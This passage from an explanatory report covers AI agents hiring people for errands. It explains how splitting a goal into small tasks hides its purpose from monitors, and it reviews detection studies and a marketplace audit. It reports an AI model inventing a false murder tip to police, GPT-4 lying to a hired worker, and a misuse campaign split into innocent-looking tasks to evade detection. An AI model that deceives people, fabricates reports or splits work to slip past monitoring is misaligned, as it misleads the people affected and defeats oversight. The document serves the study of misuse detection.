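An AI agent's own description of its decisions cannot replace such a record. When a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human from AI decisions at the shop, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, was the response. It lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, along with changes to staff schedules, as decisions that no human approved first, and describes a broken checkout tool that Luna referred to "the Board". It then argues that what matters is whether Luna owns the outcomes,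 and that Luna does. The examples are plausible, and they fit The Next Web's judgement that decisions of real consequence have followed a human prompt. But the party whose independence was in doubt chose the examples, and Luna could own the outcomes of decisions it did not make.

Reruns can't distinguish the harasser in variant (b) from the worried baker, because both give the same instruction. Changing the model is unlikely to help, since a model can't refuse over a purpose the user never disclosed. Evidence of the purpose has to come from what the user did before and after giving the instruction, such as sending the owner threatening messages or going to the café during the quiet hour the second worker identified. If the user later asked the AI agent when the owner was usually alone, the log would contain that question, which would be much stronger evidence of the purpose than the original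 instruction.

A logged approval may not reveal much either, since people can click "confirm" without reading. Their actions after they learn the result are often easier to interpret. Suppose the AI agent had sent the baker a report that mentioned the rumour, and the baker had asked about it and then added money to the account. That response would be better evidence of what the baker wanted than anything in the original instruction.

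## How dividing a goal into small tasks hides its purpose

A user's messages may eventually reveal what a set of errands was for, but few people have access to those messages. A worker or a café owner usually sees only one errand or a handful. How much they can infer about the purpose depends on how the AI agent divided the goal and whether anyone can connect the separate errands.

### From a goal to errands

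Krook calls this division "goal decomposition". In the café case, the AI agent works out which facts would help to answer the user's question, such as how many customers come in and whether deliveries still arrive. It looks up what it can online and turns each remaining fact into an errand that one person can finish in one visit. The listing gives the worker a place, a task, a price and the proof required. The AI agent can leave out the reason for the job because the worker doesn't need it to do the job.

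An AI agent may split a goal into small errands for practical reasons, without trying to conceal anything. Small errands are cheap, several workers can do them at once, and one unreliable worker spoils only one of them. Amazon advised requesters on Mechanical Turk to split up their projects for similar reasons. An AI agent would divide the baker's question the same way as the harasser's.

The details left in the listing fit many purposes. A delivery company, a guidebook publisher, a rival café and a burglar could all use a photograph of the opening hours. In one of Krook's examples, a user planning a bank robbery has an AI agent hire people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. The van rental reveals little, because people often rent vans to move house. Lock-picking lessons are less common and so a slightly stronger clue, though hobbyists take them too.

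### How much an errand reveals

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a suspicion. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 1 project in 1,000 is malicious, the odds of malice before anyone looks at the errands, called the prior odds, are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the project is malicious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the project is innocent. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally common in both cases, so it should not change the odds. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

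Suppose that 1 in 1,000 projects like the café one is malicious, and that each of the five errands is 1.2 times as likely in a malicious project as in an innocent one. Suppose also that the full pattern, with all five errands aimed at one café, is 200 times as likely in a malicious project. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Evidence considered | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of malice |
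|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 999 | 0.10% |
| One errand | 1.2 | 1.2 to 999 | 0.12% |
| Five errands, treated as independent | 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 | 2.49 to 999 | 0.25% |
| The full pattern, linked to one café | 200 | 200 to 999 | 17% |

Dividing the first number in the odds by the sum of both gives the probability, which for one errand is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 999), or about 0.12%. A moderator who reads the five listings without connecting them gets this figure each time and has no reason to act on any of them.

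Multiplying the five ratios gives 0.25%. This is correct only if the errands are independent, meaning that among malicious projects, and likewise among innocent ones, the presence of one errand doesn't change how likely the others are. Real errands are rarely independent. Someone who wants to know when a café is quiet may also want to know who is there, and the combination can be far more unusual than either request alone. The last row therefore uses a single ratio for the whole combination. Almost all of the increase in suspicion comes from linking the errands, and reading each listing more carefully could not substitute for that.

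Even then, most of the flagged projects are innocent. Out of a million projects, 1,000 would be malicious. If the full pattern appeared in 40% of those and in 0.2% of the innocent ones (a ratio of 200), a reviewer who flagged every match would flag 400 malicious projects and 1,998 innocent ones. The result also depends heavily on how common malicious projects are. A flagged project would have about a 67% chance of being malicious if 1 project in 100 were malicious, but only a 2% chance if 1 in 10,000 were.

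A ratio of 200 is probably too high for this café, because a supplier, a competitor or a prospective buyer of the business might want the same five facts. It is more plausible for the example in the JURIST commentary, in which the workers' separate observations add up to one person's daily routine. Few innocent projects need that much information about one person. Linking is useful only when innocent users rarely produce the same pattern.

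A 17% probability that a user is malicious can justify a closer look, but hardly a ban or an accusation. The posterior odds become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence. If the user then asked when the café's owner was alone, and malicious users were 20 times as likely as other users to ask this, the probability would rise to about 80%.

### Tests of linked detection

Researchers have tested linking on requests to AI models, mostly about cyberattacks, rather than on hired errands. Both cases require recognizing a harmful aim from parts that look harmless.

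*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of detecting harmful goals split across separate sessions with an AI model. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. A second detector, which tracked the components of a harmful goal that each user had already obtained, caught 75.0%. Experts had to list the components of each kind of attack in advance, so the second detector can miss attacks they didn't anticipate.

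The session-by-session detector's flags were right 96.2% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 17%, because Isak and Dressman balanced their test between attacks and harmless activity. If the split was even, the prior odds were 1 to 1, and 96.2% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 25. With only 1 malicious user in 1,000, the same detector's flags would be right about 2.5% of the time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) likewise points out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in tests designed to study it.

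Linking the parts of a task across accounts is harder because they share no user name. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that groups conversations with similar content and passes suspicious groups to a model that reads them together. In simulated traffic with 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns, compared with 55% for the best monitor that read each conversation separately. At that setting, it wrongly blocked something in 1.47% of innocent conversations, which would be about 400 in a stream of 27,200.

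With only ten innocent conversations for each harmful one, the linked monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, with a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. Brown and colleagues conclude that linking helps but does not solve the problem. They count catches by campaign and false alarms by conversation, so their figures don't give a likelihood ratio for the café calculation.

False alarms are hard to avoid because innocent people also act in coordinated ways. Khilar (2026) studied attempts to copy a model by questioning it through many accounts, in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. Students with the same homework deadline send similar questions, as do a company's automated scripts. When Khilar simulated innocent groups testing a model on a standard set of maths problems, one detector flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real copying.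 For hired errands, the equivalent might be a café chain whose listings would look coordinated because it pays for the same five checks at every branch.

Choosing when to flag a harmful goal is difficult even when all the requests are in one conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on harmful goals divided into between three and 13 requests. Many of the monitors separated harmful conversations from harmless ones well. But those that focused on the AI agent's actions raised their first flag at a useful time in only 33% to 50% of the harmful cases. The useful period ran from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. In the café example, a reviewer likewise has little reason to stop the user after two errands, but after the fifth the user already has the information.

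### Who could connect the errands

The company that provides the AI agent or its model is in the best position to connect the tasks, because it may receive the user's instruction and the text of every listing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who targeted about thirty organizations and gave Claude small, seemingly innocent tasks without the full context. After detecting suspicious activity in September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. By the time Anthropic had connected the tasks, the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

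Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If someone splits a project among different companies' models, each company sees only its own part. The problem is similar but smaller when the project is split among several accounts with one provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminal groups that seemed separate and used their own tools. Investigators concluded from the groups' approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation.

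Tracing requests to an account can also identify the wrong person. The same report describes an attacker who spent about three weeks using a stolen API key to target other organizations. Anyone who attributed those requests to the key's owner would have blamed the person it was stolen from.

A marketplace sees more of the errands, though less of the plan. All five café listings contain the same address, so a simple search could connect them even if they came from five accounts. The search would fail if the AI agent had spread the listings across several marketplaces, with one or two on each. It would also fail in JURIST's example, where each worker goes to a different address and the listings need not name the person being watched. The commentary adds that the platform releases payment automatically, and nobody on its staff sees enough to understand what the errands are for. Screening listings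 one by one can still catch those that are openly abusive.

A payment company might connect accounts that a marketplace would think are unrelated, even across several marketplaces. Isak and Dressman suggest payment instruments, such as cards, as one link that is harder to spread across accounts than a user ID. Banks face a similar problem with money launderers, who move funds through many accounts at different institutions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England studied this in Project Hertha, which the BIS Innovation Hub describes in *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*.

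The project used artificial data on 1.8 million bank accounts, 1% of them illicit, and allowed each detection system to flag 1% of accounts. Banks working separately found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system's operator, which could see transfers between banks but knew less about customers, found 39%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they identified 12% more illicit accounts than they had alone. For some complex schemes, the network analysis doubled detection accuracy.

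The banks flagged as many accounts as there were illicit ones, so the 44% also means that more than half of the flagged accounts were innocent, even though malice was ten times as common as in the café calculation.

Payment records would reveal less about hired errands than about money laundering. Money laundering consists of payments, so the pattern of transfers is evidence of the crime, while a $5 payment for a photograph is not. If the user funds a marketplace account with a single deposit, the payment company may not see the five errands at all. It could tell a marketplace that two requesters share a card, but it would need the listings to know that both are interested in the same café. Combining the two sets of records would help, but it would also let companies watch many more innocent customers. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that even its narrower scheme, which used little personal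 data, would raise complex legal and practical questions.

### What a human organizer would change

Armies, companies and criminal gangs have long told people only what they need to know to do their part. Krook compares the AI agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan. If a human organizer posted the same five café errands, the likelihood ratios would be the same, because they depend on what the errands are and who tends to want them.

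Attacks split into small tasks can now be faster and cheaper to carry out. Mehta and Deshkumar note that attackers who needed accomplices for physical acts had to find them through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, which limited how many they could recruit. A marketplace that software can use directly removes much of that work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

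Cheap errands also attract bakers, researchers and delivery companies, so they don't necessarily make a given project more suspicious. If innocent projects multiply faster than malicious ones, the prior odds of malice fall, and a larger share of the alarms raised by the same pattern are false. The odds rise if harassers are the main users. Either way, reviewers have more projects to check.

The other difference is that no person coordinates the work. A person who hires five others for someone else may become suspicious, refuse to continue or later testify. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were more likely than models to refuse to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42% of people followed fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for GPT-4, which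 is now an old model. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

The instructions in those experiments were explicit requests to cheat. In variant (b), the user hides the purpose, so a human coordinator would have no such request to refuse either. But a person arranging the visits might notice that every question was about the same café and ask the user why.

An AI agent could ask too, if its developer had built it to. It has the full list of five errands before it hires anyone, while no worker sees them all and a marketplace may not either. The agent can't testify afterwards, but its log may contain the entire plan, a record that a careful human go-between would avoid keeping.

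## What outsiders can learn from a hiring marketplace

Most people affected by a set of errands will never see the AI agent's log, so they have to start with the marketplace's public listings. Mehta and Deshkumar used the 303 listings RentAHuman displayed on February 20, 2026, less than three weeks after it opened, to study how many requesters were software and how many tasks were abusive.

### How the listings reached the site

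The most useful field was the requester's ID, whose prefix identifies the channel. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that a requester cannot choose the prefix. By this measure, 47 listings arrived through MCP, 52 through the API and 204 through the website. The two programmatic channels, MCP and the API, account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

The 99 listings behind that figure came from only 28 account IDs, and the five busiest posted 49 of them, so the habits of a few users could change the share considerably. The programmatic share was also falling. More than half of the sample dates from February 5 to 9, and the share among later listings was 24.3%.

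A separate field is supposed to record what kind of requester posted the task. It read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels, and "other" or "founder" for the remaining three. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that RentAHuman can distinguish people from AI agents because its users "identify themselves", but users can choose not to. By May, some listings carried an agent or bot label, but YeckehZaare cautions that such labels cannot show who designed or supervised a task.

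### Signs of software at work

Since the label was useless, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for traces of automation in the listings themselves, starting with speed. In the programmatic channels, 41.8% of consecutive listings appeared less than a minute apart, and the median gap was four minutes. On the website, the figures were 16.7% and 34 minutes. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". That is too fast for a person to compose each listing between posts, but a person could have written all 20 in advance and used a short script to send them.

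They also compared titles with a text-matching program and found 55 groups of near-duplicates, some of them from a single account. Probably no one wrote those titles one by one. But a person copying and pasting would produce the same result as software, so repetition is weaker evidence of automation than speed is.

The third sign was a web address where software could collect the results. A system called GroundAssist posted at least seven listings through the API. In the listings, it asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer, with the time of the call, to a web address. Some of the addresses were temporary tunnels, which pass data from the internet to a program on a private computer. Another was 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the device using it.

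Mehta and Deshkumar take the last address, 127.0.0.1, as a sign that a program wrote the listing, and they are probably right, since a person writing to a stranger would have no reason to include it. They also describe a closed loop in which software sends the question and receives the answer with no human involved. The tunnels could have worked, but a worker who opened 127.0.0.1 on a phone would have reached only the phone, so that address looks more like a leftover from someone's testing.

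### What the channel cannot prove

A listing sent through a programmatic channel doesn't necessarily come from an AI agent acting alone. The baker from the café example could write a listing by hand and send it with an API key, or an AI agent could draft one and wait for a person to approve it. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge both possibilities. A company could also run an ordinary script, with no AI model in it, that requests the same phone call every morning. Mehta and Deshkumar's three signs of automation don't exclude this case, because they indicate software of any kind.

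Posting through the website doesn't prove that a person wrote the listing either, because an AI agent can operate a browser and a person may paste in text from a chatbot. This is why the study calls 32.7% a lower bound. The bound applies to the use of software to post listings, and the share that AI agents posted on their own initiative could be higher or lower than 32.7%.

Some listings look like the work of an independent AI agent, but the public record has no field for who had the idea. An account named "Cursor Agent", apparently running inside a code editor, posted seven software and design tasks. The study suggests that a coding assistant might have outsourced them without the programmer's knowledge. Another account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, gave exact dimensions, and explained, "I need a body." Both accounts used MCP, and Bubo Dangerson posted its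 listings less than two minutes apart. A person could still have come up with the listings, since anyone can choose any display name and write in a robot's voice for fun.

The channel is even weaker evidence of intent. Two of the most openly dishonest listings in the sample, one for creating email accounts in bulk and one for impersonating somebody in job interviews, came through the website. If the harasser in variant (b) of the café case typed all five errands into the same web form, and the harmless baker in variant (a) left everything to an AI agent with an API key, a moderator who treated programmatic posts as suspect would investigate the baker rather than the harasser.

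### Six classes of abuse

To measure abuse, two coders independently read all 303 listings and marked each one as relevant to security or not. They discussed any disagreements and counted a listing as harmless if they still couldn't agree. They then sorted the relevant listings into six classes.

| Class | Listings | What one of them asked for | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Open new Gmail and Google Voice accounts and hand them over | $13 |
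| Identity proxy | 4 | Play another person in job interviews and daily meetings | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone a public library and report its hours | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, with 500 places on offer | $1 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | Assist with the codes that protect logins | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link and pass its identity check | $4 |

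The study's summary gives $25 per worker as the median price of abusive work, but that figure covers all listings, including harmless ones, and excludes two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Four of the six classes of abuse, which contain 30 of the 35 abusive listings, had medians of $13 or less, so most of the abuse probably cost less than $25 per worker. A requester could still spend a considerable amount, since 100 accounts at $15 each come to $1,500.

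Some of these listings are hard to explain innocently. A requester who wants "discretion and confidentiality at all times" from someone attending interviews under another name is deceiving an employer. The largest class of listings is much more mixed. One requester wanted a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person, which resembles the hypothetical surveillance in the JURIST commentary. But the class also includes the library calls, a request for photographs of a glacier with location data, and delivering a cold drink to a man in Barcelona, apparently the Pepsi errand that Krook quotes.

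Both coders marked the drink request as relevant to security. This makes some sense, because a service that can send a stranger to a particular person at 19:30 could be put to worse uses. But the label then describes what a task could be used for, and the requester may only have wanted a drink. The café errands would fall into this class in both variants (a) and (b). Without the class, 23 listings remain, or 7.6% of the sample.

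Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier research on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelancing site, where around 30% of jobs involved abuse such as creating accounts and solving CAPTCHAs. The definitions differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, nothing in the February sample suggests that a marketplace for AI agents attracts a larger share of abuse than one for people.

### How far the coders agreed

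The study reports an agreement of 0.86 on the first question, relevant or not. This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two coders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most listings were harmless, so two coders who marked nearly everything "not relevant" would agree most of the time even if they hadn't read the listings.

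The reported value doesn't fit the other numbers in the paper. The coders disagreed about 24 listings, so they agreed about 279 of 303, or 92.1%. Chance agreement is lowest when the coders' labels divide about equally between the two answers, and even then, 24 disagreements give a kappa of no more than about 0.84. If each coder had marked 51 listings as relevant, which is the number of abuse cases in the paper's later test of screening rules, chance agreement would be 72.0% and kappa about 0.72:

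(0.921 − 0.720) ÷ (1 − 0.720) ≈ 0.72

With 35 relevant listings each, it would be about 0.61. The coders still agreed far more often than they would have by chance, but they found the boundary of abuse harder to draw than a reader would infer from 0.86.

### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then asked whether a marketplace could catch such listings automatically. They wrote seven simple rules to detect requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, passcodes, impersonation, social media following, and many openings at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 listings. They counted 51 of these as abuse and one as a false alarm, and concluded that basic screening is feasible and that RentAHuman had none at the time.

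This result is less remarkable than it looks because the rules, which are a few keywords and thresholds, were tested on the same listings their writers had used to learn what abuse looked like. The paper argues that writing the rules after labelling the listings prevented circularity. This order is meant to keep the rules from influencing the labels, but it lets the labels influence the rules. Someone who has just read eight requests to create accounts can easily write a rule that catches those eight, but that rule may do much worse on next month's listings. The rules also influenced two of the labels, because they flagged two borderline listings that the coders then re-examined and added to the count of abuse.

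The totals also don't match. The six classes contain 35 cases, and fewer distinct listings if the paper counted twice the two that it assigned to two classes, but the rules have 51 correct flags. The discrepancy is clearest in the rule for many places at a low price, which has 34 correct flags. The four identity listings and the passcode listing each offered a single place, so this rule could have correctly flagged at most 30 of the classified cases. At least four of its correct flags must therefore be for listings outside the six classes, although the paper says that the coders assigned every relevant listing to one of them.

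The extra cases could be genuine abuse that the table of classes leaves out. If only the 35 cases in the table count as abuse, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms, or about one in three instead of one in 52. The rules would then have stopped at least 17 of the 268 other listings. Harmless surveys can also have a low price and many places.

Other totals conflict too. The text gives 50,953 applications, but the breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The numbers differ by 21,000, and the published application rate of 5.3% matches the smaller one, so the larger one is probably a copying error. The paper also describes 295 of the 303 listings as filled or partly filled, although 168 were still open. The 295 seems to be the number of places filled. Neither error affects the rules, but both are reasons to treat the study's exact counts with caution.

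A corrected version of Mehta and Deshkumar's study may exist. On February 24, the preprint's public record showed one version and listed Mehta as the only author, but the full text lists both. That text still contains the mismatched totals, and in August YeckehZaare still cited the work as a preprint by Mehta alone.

A fair test would run the rules unchanged on listings posted later and compare the flags with the judgement of coders who had never seen the rules. Outsiders would struggle to do this with the existing data because Mehta and Deshkumar plan to release their raw listings only to approved researchers. The one comparable result, from YeckehZaare's audit, is discouraging. Keyword rules for detecting what proof a listing demands found only 25 of the 241 tasks that human coders judged to require proof of identity.

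A requester who knows the rules could also avoid them, as the study points out, by rephrasing a task, keeping all messages on the site or splitting one large listing into several small ones. The café errands would not need these precautions. Each of the five listings is for one worker and asks for a photograph, a head count or a short conversation, so none of the seven rules would flag it in any variant.

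### Ten minutes outside Porto's city hall

The errand in Porto, which paid €9 for walking in circles on video, would pass the same screening. The listing, which Pérez Colomé reported in October 2026, also included instructions to be respectful and not to block traffic or entrances, but no motive for the errand.

The listing could have several purposes. A developer might need footage of a person walking to test software that recognizes movement. A new requester might want to find out whether workers will follow a pointless instruction, or an artist might be making a film. Somebody planning a disturbance might want to know whether guards react to a person who lingers by the entrance. All of them could have written the same words and paid the same €9, so by Bayes' rule the listing should hardly change anyone's estimate of which one did. The polite instruction about entrances doesn't help either,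 because a considerate artist and a cautious troublemaker would both include it.

The video would show the square, the route and the passers-by, and the worker could confirm having read the listing and received the money, but neither would establish the task's purpose. Only the requester can explain that, and an outsider would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Readers know the reason for the equally odd errand in Budapest because the artist behind it spoke to the newspaper. A passer-by who believed the worker's sign would not have thought to look for an artist.

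### What each observer can see

Journalists are good at this kind of inquiry because they can write to a requester, interview a worker or take a job themselves, as the Ars Technica reporter tried to do. Their weakness is that people with something to hide usually choose not to answer.

Researchers can read hundreds of listings and notice patterns that no single worker would see, such as one account using three names. But they cannot see private messages, and ethical limits restrict what they can try. For the February study, one of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places. But a listing would look the same in the public data if the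 requester had lost interest and closed it.

The target of an errand starts with the least information. The café's owner sees customers and has no reason to search a hiring site for the café's address. If the owner did search, they might find the five listings, with a display name that the requester can change at will. The police start with the same public pages and whatever the owner reports, but they can also question the workers and ask the companies for help.

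| Observer | Can see unaided | Can learn by asking | Usually out of reach without a company's cooperation or a legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Individual listings, prices, display names | A requester's or worker's own story | Records that would confirm the story |
| Researcher | All public listings, with IDs and posting times | Little, if the study avoids contact with users | Private messages; accounts that share an email address or a card |
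| Target | The people at the scene; the listing, if the target thinks to look | What a worker was told to do | The requester's legal name and other errands posted from hidden accounts |
| Police | Public listings and the victim's report | Workers' statements; records that companies hand over voluntarily | The account holder, the card holder and the instruction to the AI agent |

Most of the information needed for attribution is in the last column. A legal order, such as a court's demand for documents or a search warrant, can compel a company or person to hand over private records. Countries differ on who can obtain such an order and for what. For the café, an investigator might need separate orders for RentAHuman, Stripe and the company that provides the AI model.

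An investigator would have to obtain these orders one at a time, because each company may know only the next link. RentAHuman's records may not show which company's model the AI agent was using, since an API key looks the same whatever software sends it and the display name "Claude" doesn't prove which model was used. The investigator might have to reach the user first and find out from them, or from their laptop, where the conversation took place. An order can also produce only records that someone has kept. If the harasser never told the AI agent the motive, the investigator may see only the same five errands as the researcher.

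### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

Even a company with all the records may take a long time to notice an incident. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and reported seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. It had invented all of this. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

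The case is useful here only as a measure of delay, because the AI agent did not hire anybody. Detection took 72 days and notification took another nine, for a total of 81. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. During that time, they had the tip but did not know that an AI model had written it. Their system had marked it as spam and never passed it to the homicide investigators, and officials did not explain why.

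This should have been an easy case in one respect, because Anthropic had both developed and used the model and could get the records without going through a marketplace, payment company or court. The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The model could therefore submit a false tip without breaking any of the more specific prohibitions, and the record of it could be among those of a large batch of routine tasks.

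The case was hard to detect in another respect, because nobody complained. The police had no reason to contact Anthropic about a message in a spam folder, whereas a café owner losing customers might ask questions within days. One incident isn't enough to show how long detection usually takes.

Outsiders also depended on the company to disclose the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour, including the submission of sensitive forms. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to have been minimal and did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved, and the Philadelphia police then gave their own account of the dates, which lets the public calculate the delay.

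If the model had paid a worker to submit the tip, the police might have had a person to question. But a search of Anthropic's records for forms the model had submitted would have missed the tip, because the worker would have sent it from their own phone.

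## What hired workers know and what they reveal

A worker who submitted a false tip from their own phone would leave the police a device to trace, a marketplace profile and a payment record, while the requester might leave only a display name. Ordinary errands also reveal more about the worker than the requester, because a listing usually states what the worker must prove but need not explain who wants the job done or why.

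### What listings ask of workers

In the May 2026 audit of 981 listings, published at the HCOMP 2026 conference, YeckehZaare examined what tasks required of workers. Of the listings, 779 offered a task. Two coders independently checked each of these for 13 requirements, and a third settled disagreements. Eleven requirements are kinds of evidence, and the other two are physical-world action and recurring monitoring.

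| Requirement | What the worker has to do or supply | Listings | Share of 779 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Confirm the work in writing | 450 | 57.8% |
| Physical-world action | Do something in the physical world | 378 | 48.5% |
| Photo | Send a photograph | 289 | 37.1% |
| Identity | Supply something that identifies them individually | 241 | 30.9% |
| Link | Send a web link | 231 | 29.7% |
| Video | Send a video | 207 | 26.6% |
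| Account | Sign in to, verify or post from an outside account | 190 | 24.4% |
| Screenshot | Send a screenshot | 158 | 20.3% |
| Recurring monitoring | Work, be available or send evidence on separate occasions | 151 | 19.4% |
| Public post | Publish something that other people can see | 123 | 15.8% |
| Location | Show where they were | 83 | 10.7% |
| Financial | Show a purchase, receipt or balance | 80 | 10.3% |
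| Phone | Make a call or send a text | 43 | 5.5% |

These are requests, and the data doesn't show how many workers complied. The coders also did not separate evidence that a job was done from the job itself, and in the café case the photograph of the opening hours is both.

The results depend heavily on definitions. In an earlier round of coding, 25.9% of all listings were counted as asking for proof of location, but that figure wrongly included tasks that only had to be done in a particular place. YeckehZaare then wrote clearer definitions and hired two new coders, who agreed well on all 13 requirements, though least well on recurring monitoring and location.

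YeckehZaare also designed a score from 0 to 5. A listing's most demanding requirement sets its starting score, which is 2 for a photograph, 3 for a video and 4 for proof of identity or recurring monitoring. The listing gains a point if it requires more than one kind of evidence, another if it combines physical action with evidence or monitoring, and another if the worker must post publicly or use a personal account. The total is capped at 5.

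The café photograph starts at 2 and gains a point for the visit, so it scores 3. If the AI agent also asked for location data to check that the worker had been there, the score would rise to the maximum of 5, because a visit combined with a photograph and proof of location starts at 4 and the extra points would take it past 5.

By this measure, 438 of the 779 listings (56.2%) scored 4 or 5, which YeckehZaare calls "severe". The word refers to a range on the author's own scale, which no workers helped to design, and doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. The 438 listings contain 154 different combinations of requirements, so two listings with the same score can require very different things. The separate figures in the table are therefore more informative than the score.

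Nobody has published a similar audit of what requesters reveal to workers, but it would probably find much less disclosure, since RentAHuman's form doesn't ask for a purpose. YeckehZaare cites contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who shares it, why and under what conditions. A worker who doesn't know a task's purpose can't judge whether to send a stranger proof of identity for it.

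### Whether AI agents ask for more

Listings labelled as human scored 4 or 5 about as often (55.9%) as those labelled as an AI agent or bot (58.3%). The comparison excludes 31 listings labelled "other". YeckehZaare found a larger difference in the share that asked for at least one of physical-world action, proof of location or recurring monitoring, with 75.0% of listings labelled as an AI agent or bot (54 of 72) doing so, compared with 55.3% of those labelled as human (374 of 676).

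Physical-world action accounts for the whole 75.0%, since 54 of the 72 AI agent or bot listings asked for it, compared with 44.7% of the listings with a human label. Proof of location was rarer among the AI agent or bot listings, at 2.8% compared with 11.7%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AI agents hire people to go places and handle things, which software can't do itself, than that they watch workers more closely.

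Even that is uncertain, because the labels are unverified. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and one name accounts for half of the listings, including 25 of the 28 that asked for recurring monitoring. Without that name's listings, requests for monitoring were less common in the AI agent or bot group than in the human group, although the difference in the combined measure remained.

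The results also differed by kind of work. Thirty of the 72 listings were for research fieldwork, and all 30 met the combined measure. Of the other 42, 24 (57%) did, close to the figure for all the listings with a human label. YeckehZaare also chose this comparison after seeing the data, when it is easy to pick out a difference that arose by chance, and calls it a hypothesis to test on new listings.

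### Questions a worker could ask

Before agreeing to photograph the café, a worker could ask who wants the photo and what they will use it for. It would also help to know whether a person or an AI agent is answering, whether other workers are visiting the same café, and who will keep any proof of identity.

In variant (c), where the errand is to tell customers that the café is closing, the worker's best question is "How do you know?" The worker can ask this without knowing anything about the user. If the requester can't give a source, the worker has a good reason not to repeat the claim, whatever its purpose.

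If the worker asks about the photograph, an honest AI agent would say that it is an AI agent, that its user wants to know whether the café is about to close, and that it has hired four other people to check other things. It could keep the baker's name private, as long as it said it was withholding it. If the user hasn't explained why they want the information, the agent should say that it doesn't know.

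All of this would also be true in variant (b), the harassment case. The worker would get an honest answer and still not know what the photograph was for. The AI agent might make matters worse by guessing. If it said the user was "probably a supplier", the worker could easily take this as fact.

An AI agent may not know the user's instruction. If the user's agent passed the job of getting the photograph to a second agent, the second might have received only an address and a budget. An agent can also lose information it once had, as Luna lost track of its employee handbook. In either case, an honest agent would have to say it doesn't know what the errand is part of.

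The AI agent could pass the worker's question to the user. But a harasser could claim to be a supplier, so the reply would do little to distinguish variant (b) from variant (a). A written reply would still be useful because, if the user turned out to have lied about the purpose, it would be evidence against the user and would help show what the worker had believed.

Workers can't count on an honest reply. The worker in the GPT-4 test asked the right question and got a lie. Asking also takes time. YeckehZaare points out that a posted price leaves out the unpaid time workers spend finding and vetting tasks, and exchanging a few messages could take longer than taking a $5 photograph. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking also takes a risk, because criminal law can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge.

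### Whether people obey an AI supervisor

Knowing the purpose helps only if the worker is willing to refuse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect human subordinates to question or even override illegal or unethical orders, and to take responsibility for their actions. Several experiments have tested whether people resist orders more or less when they come from a machine.

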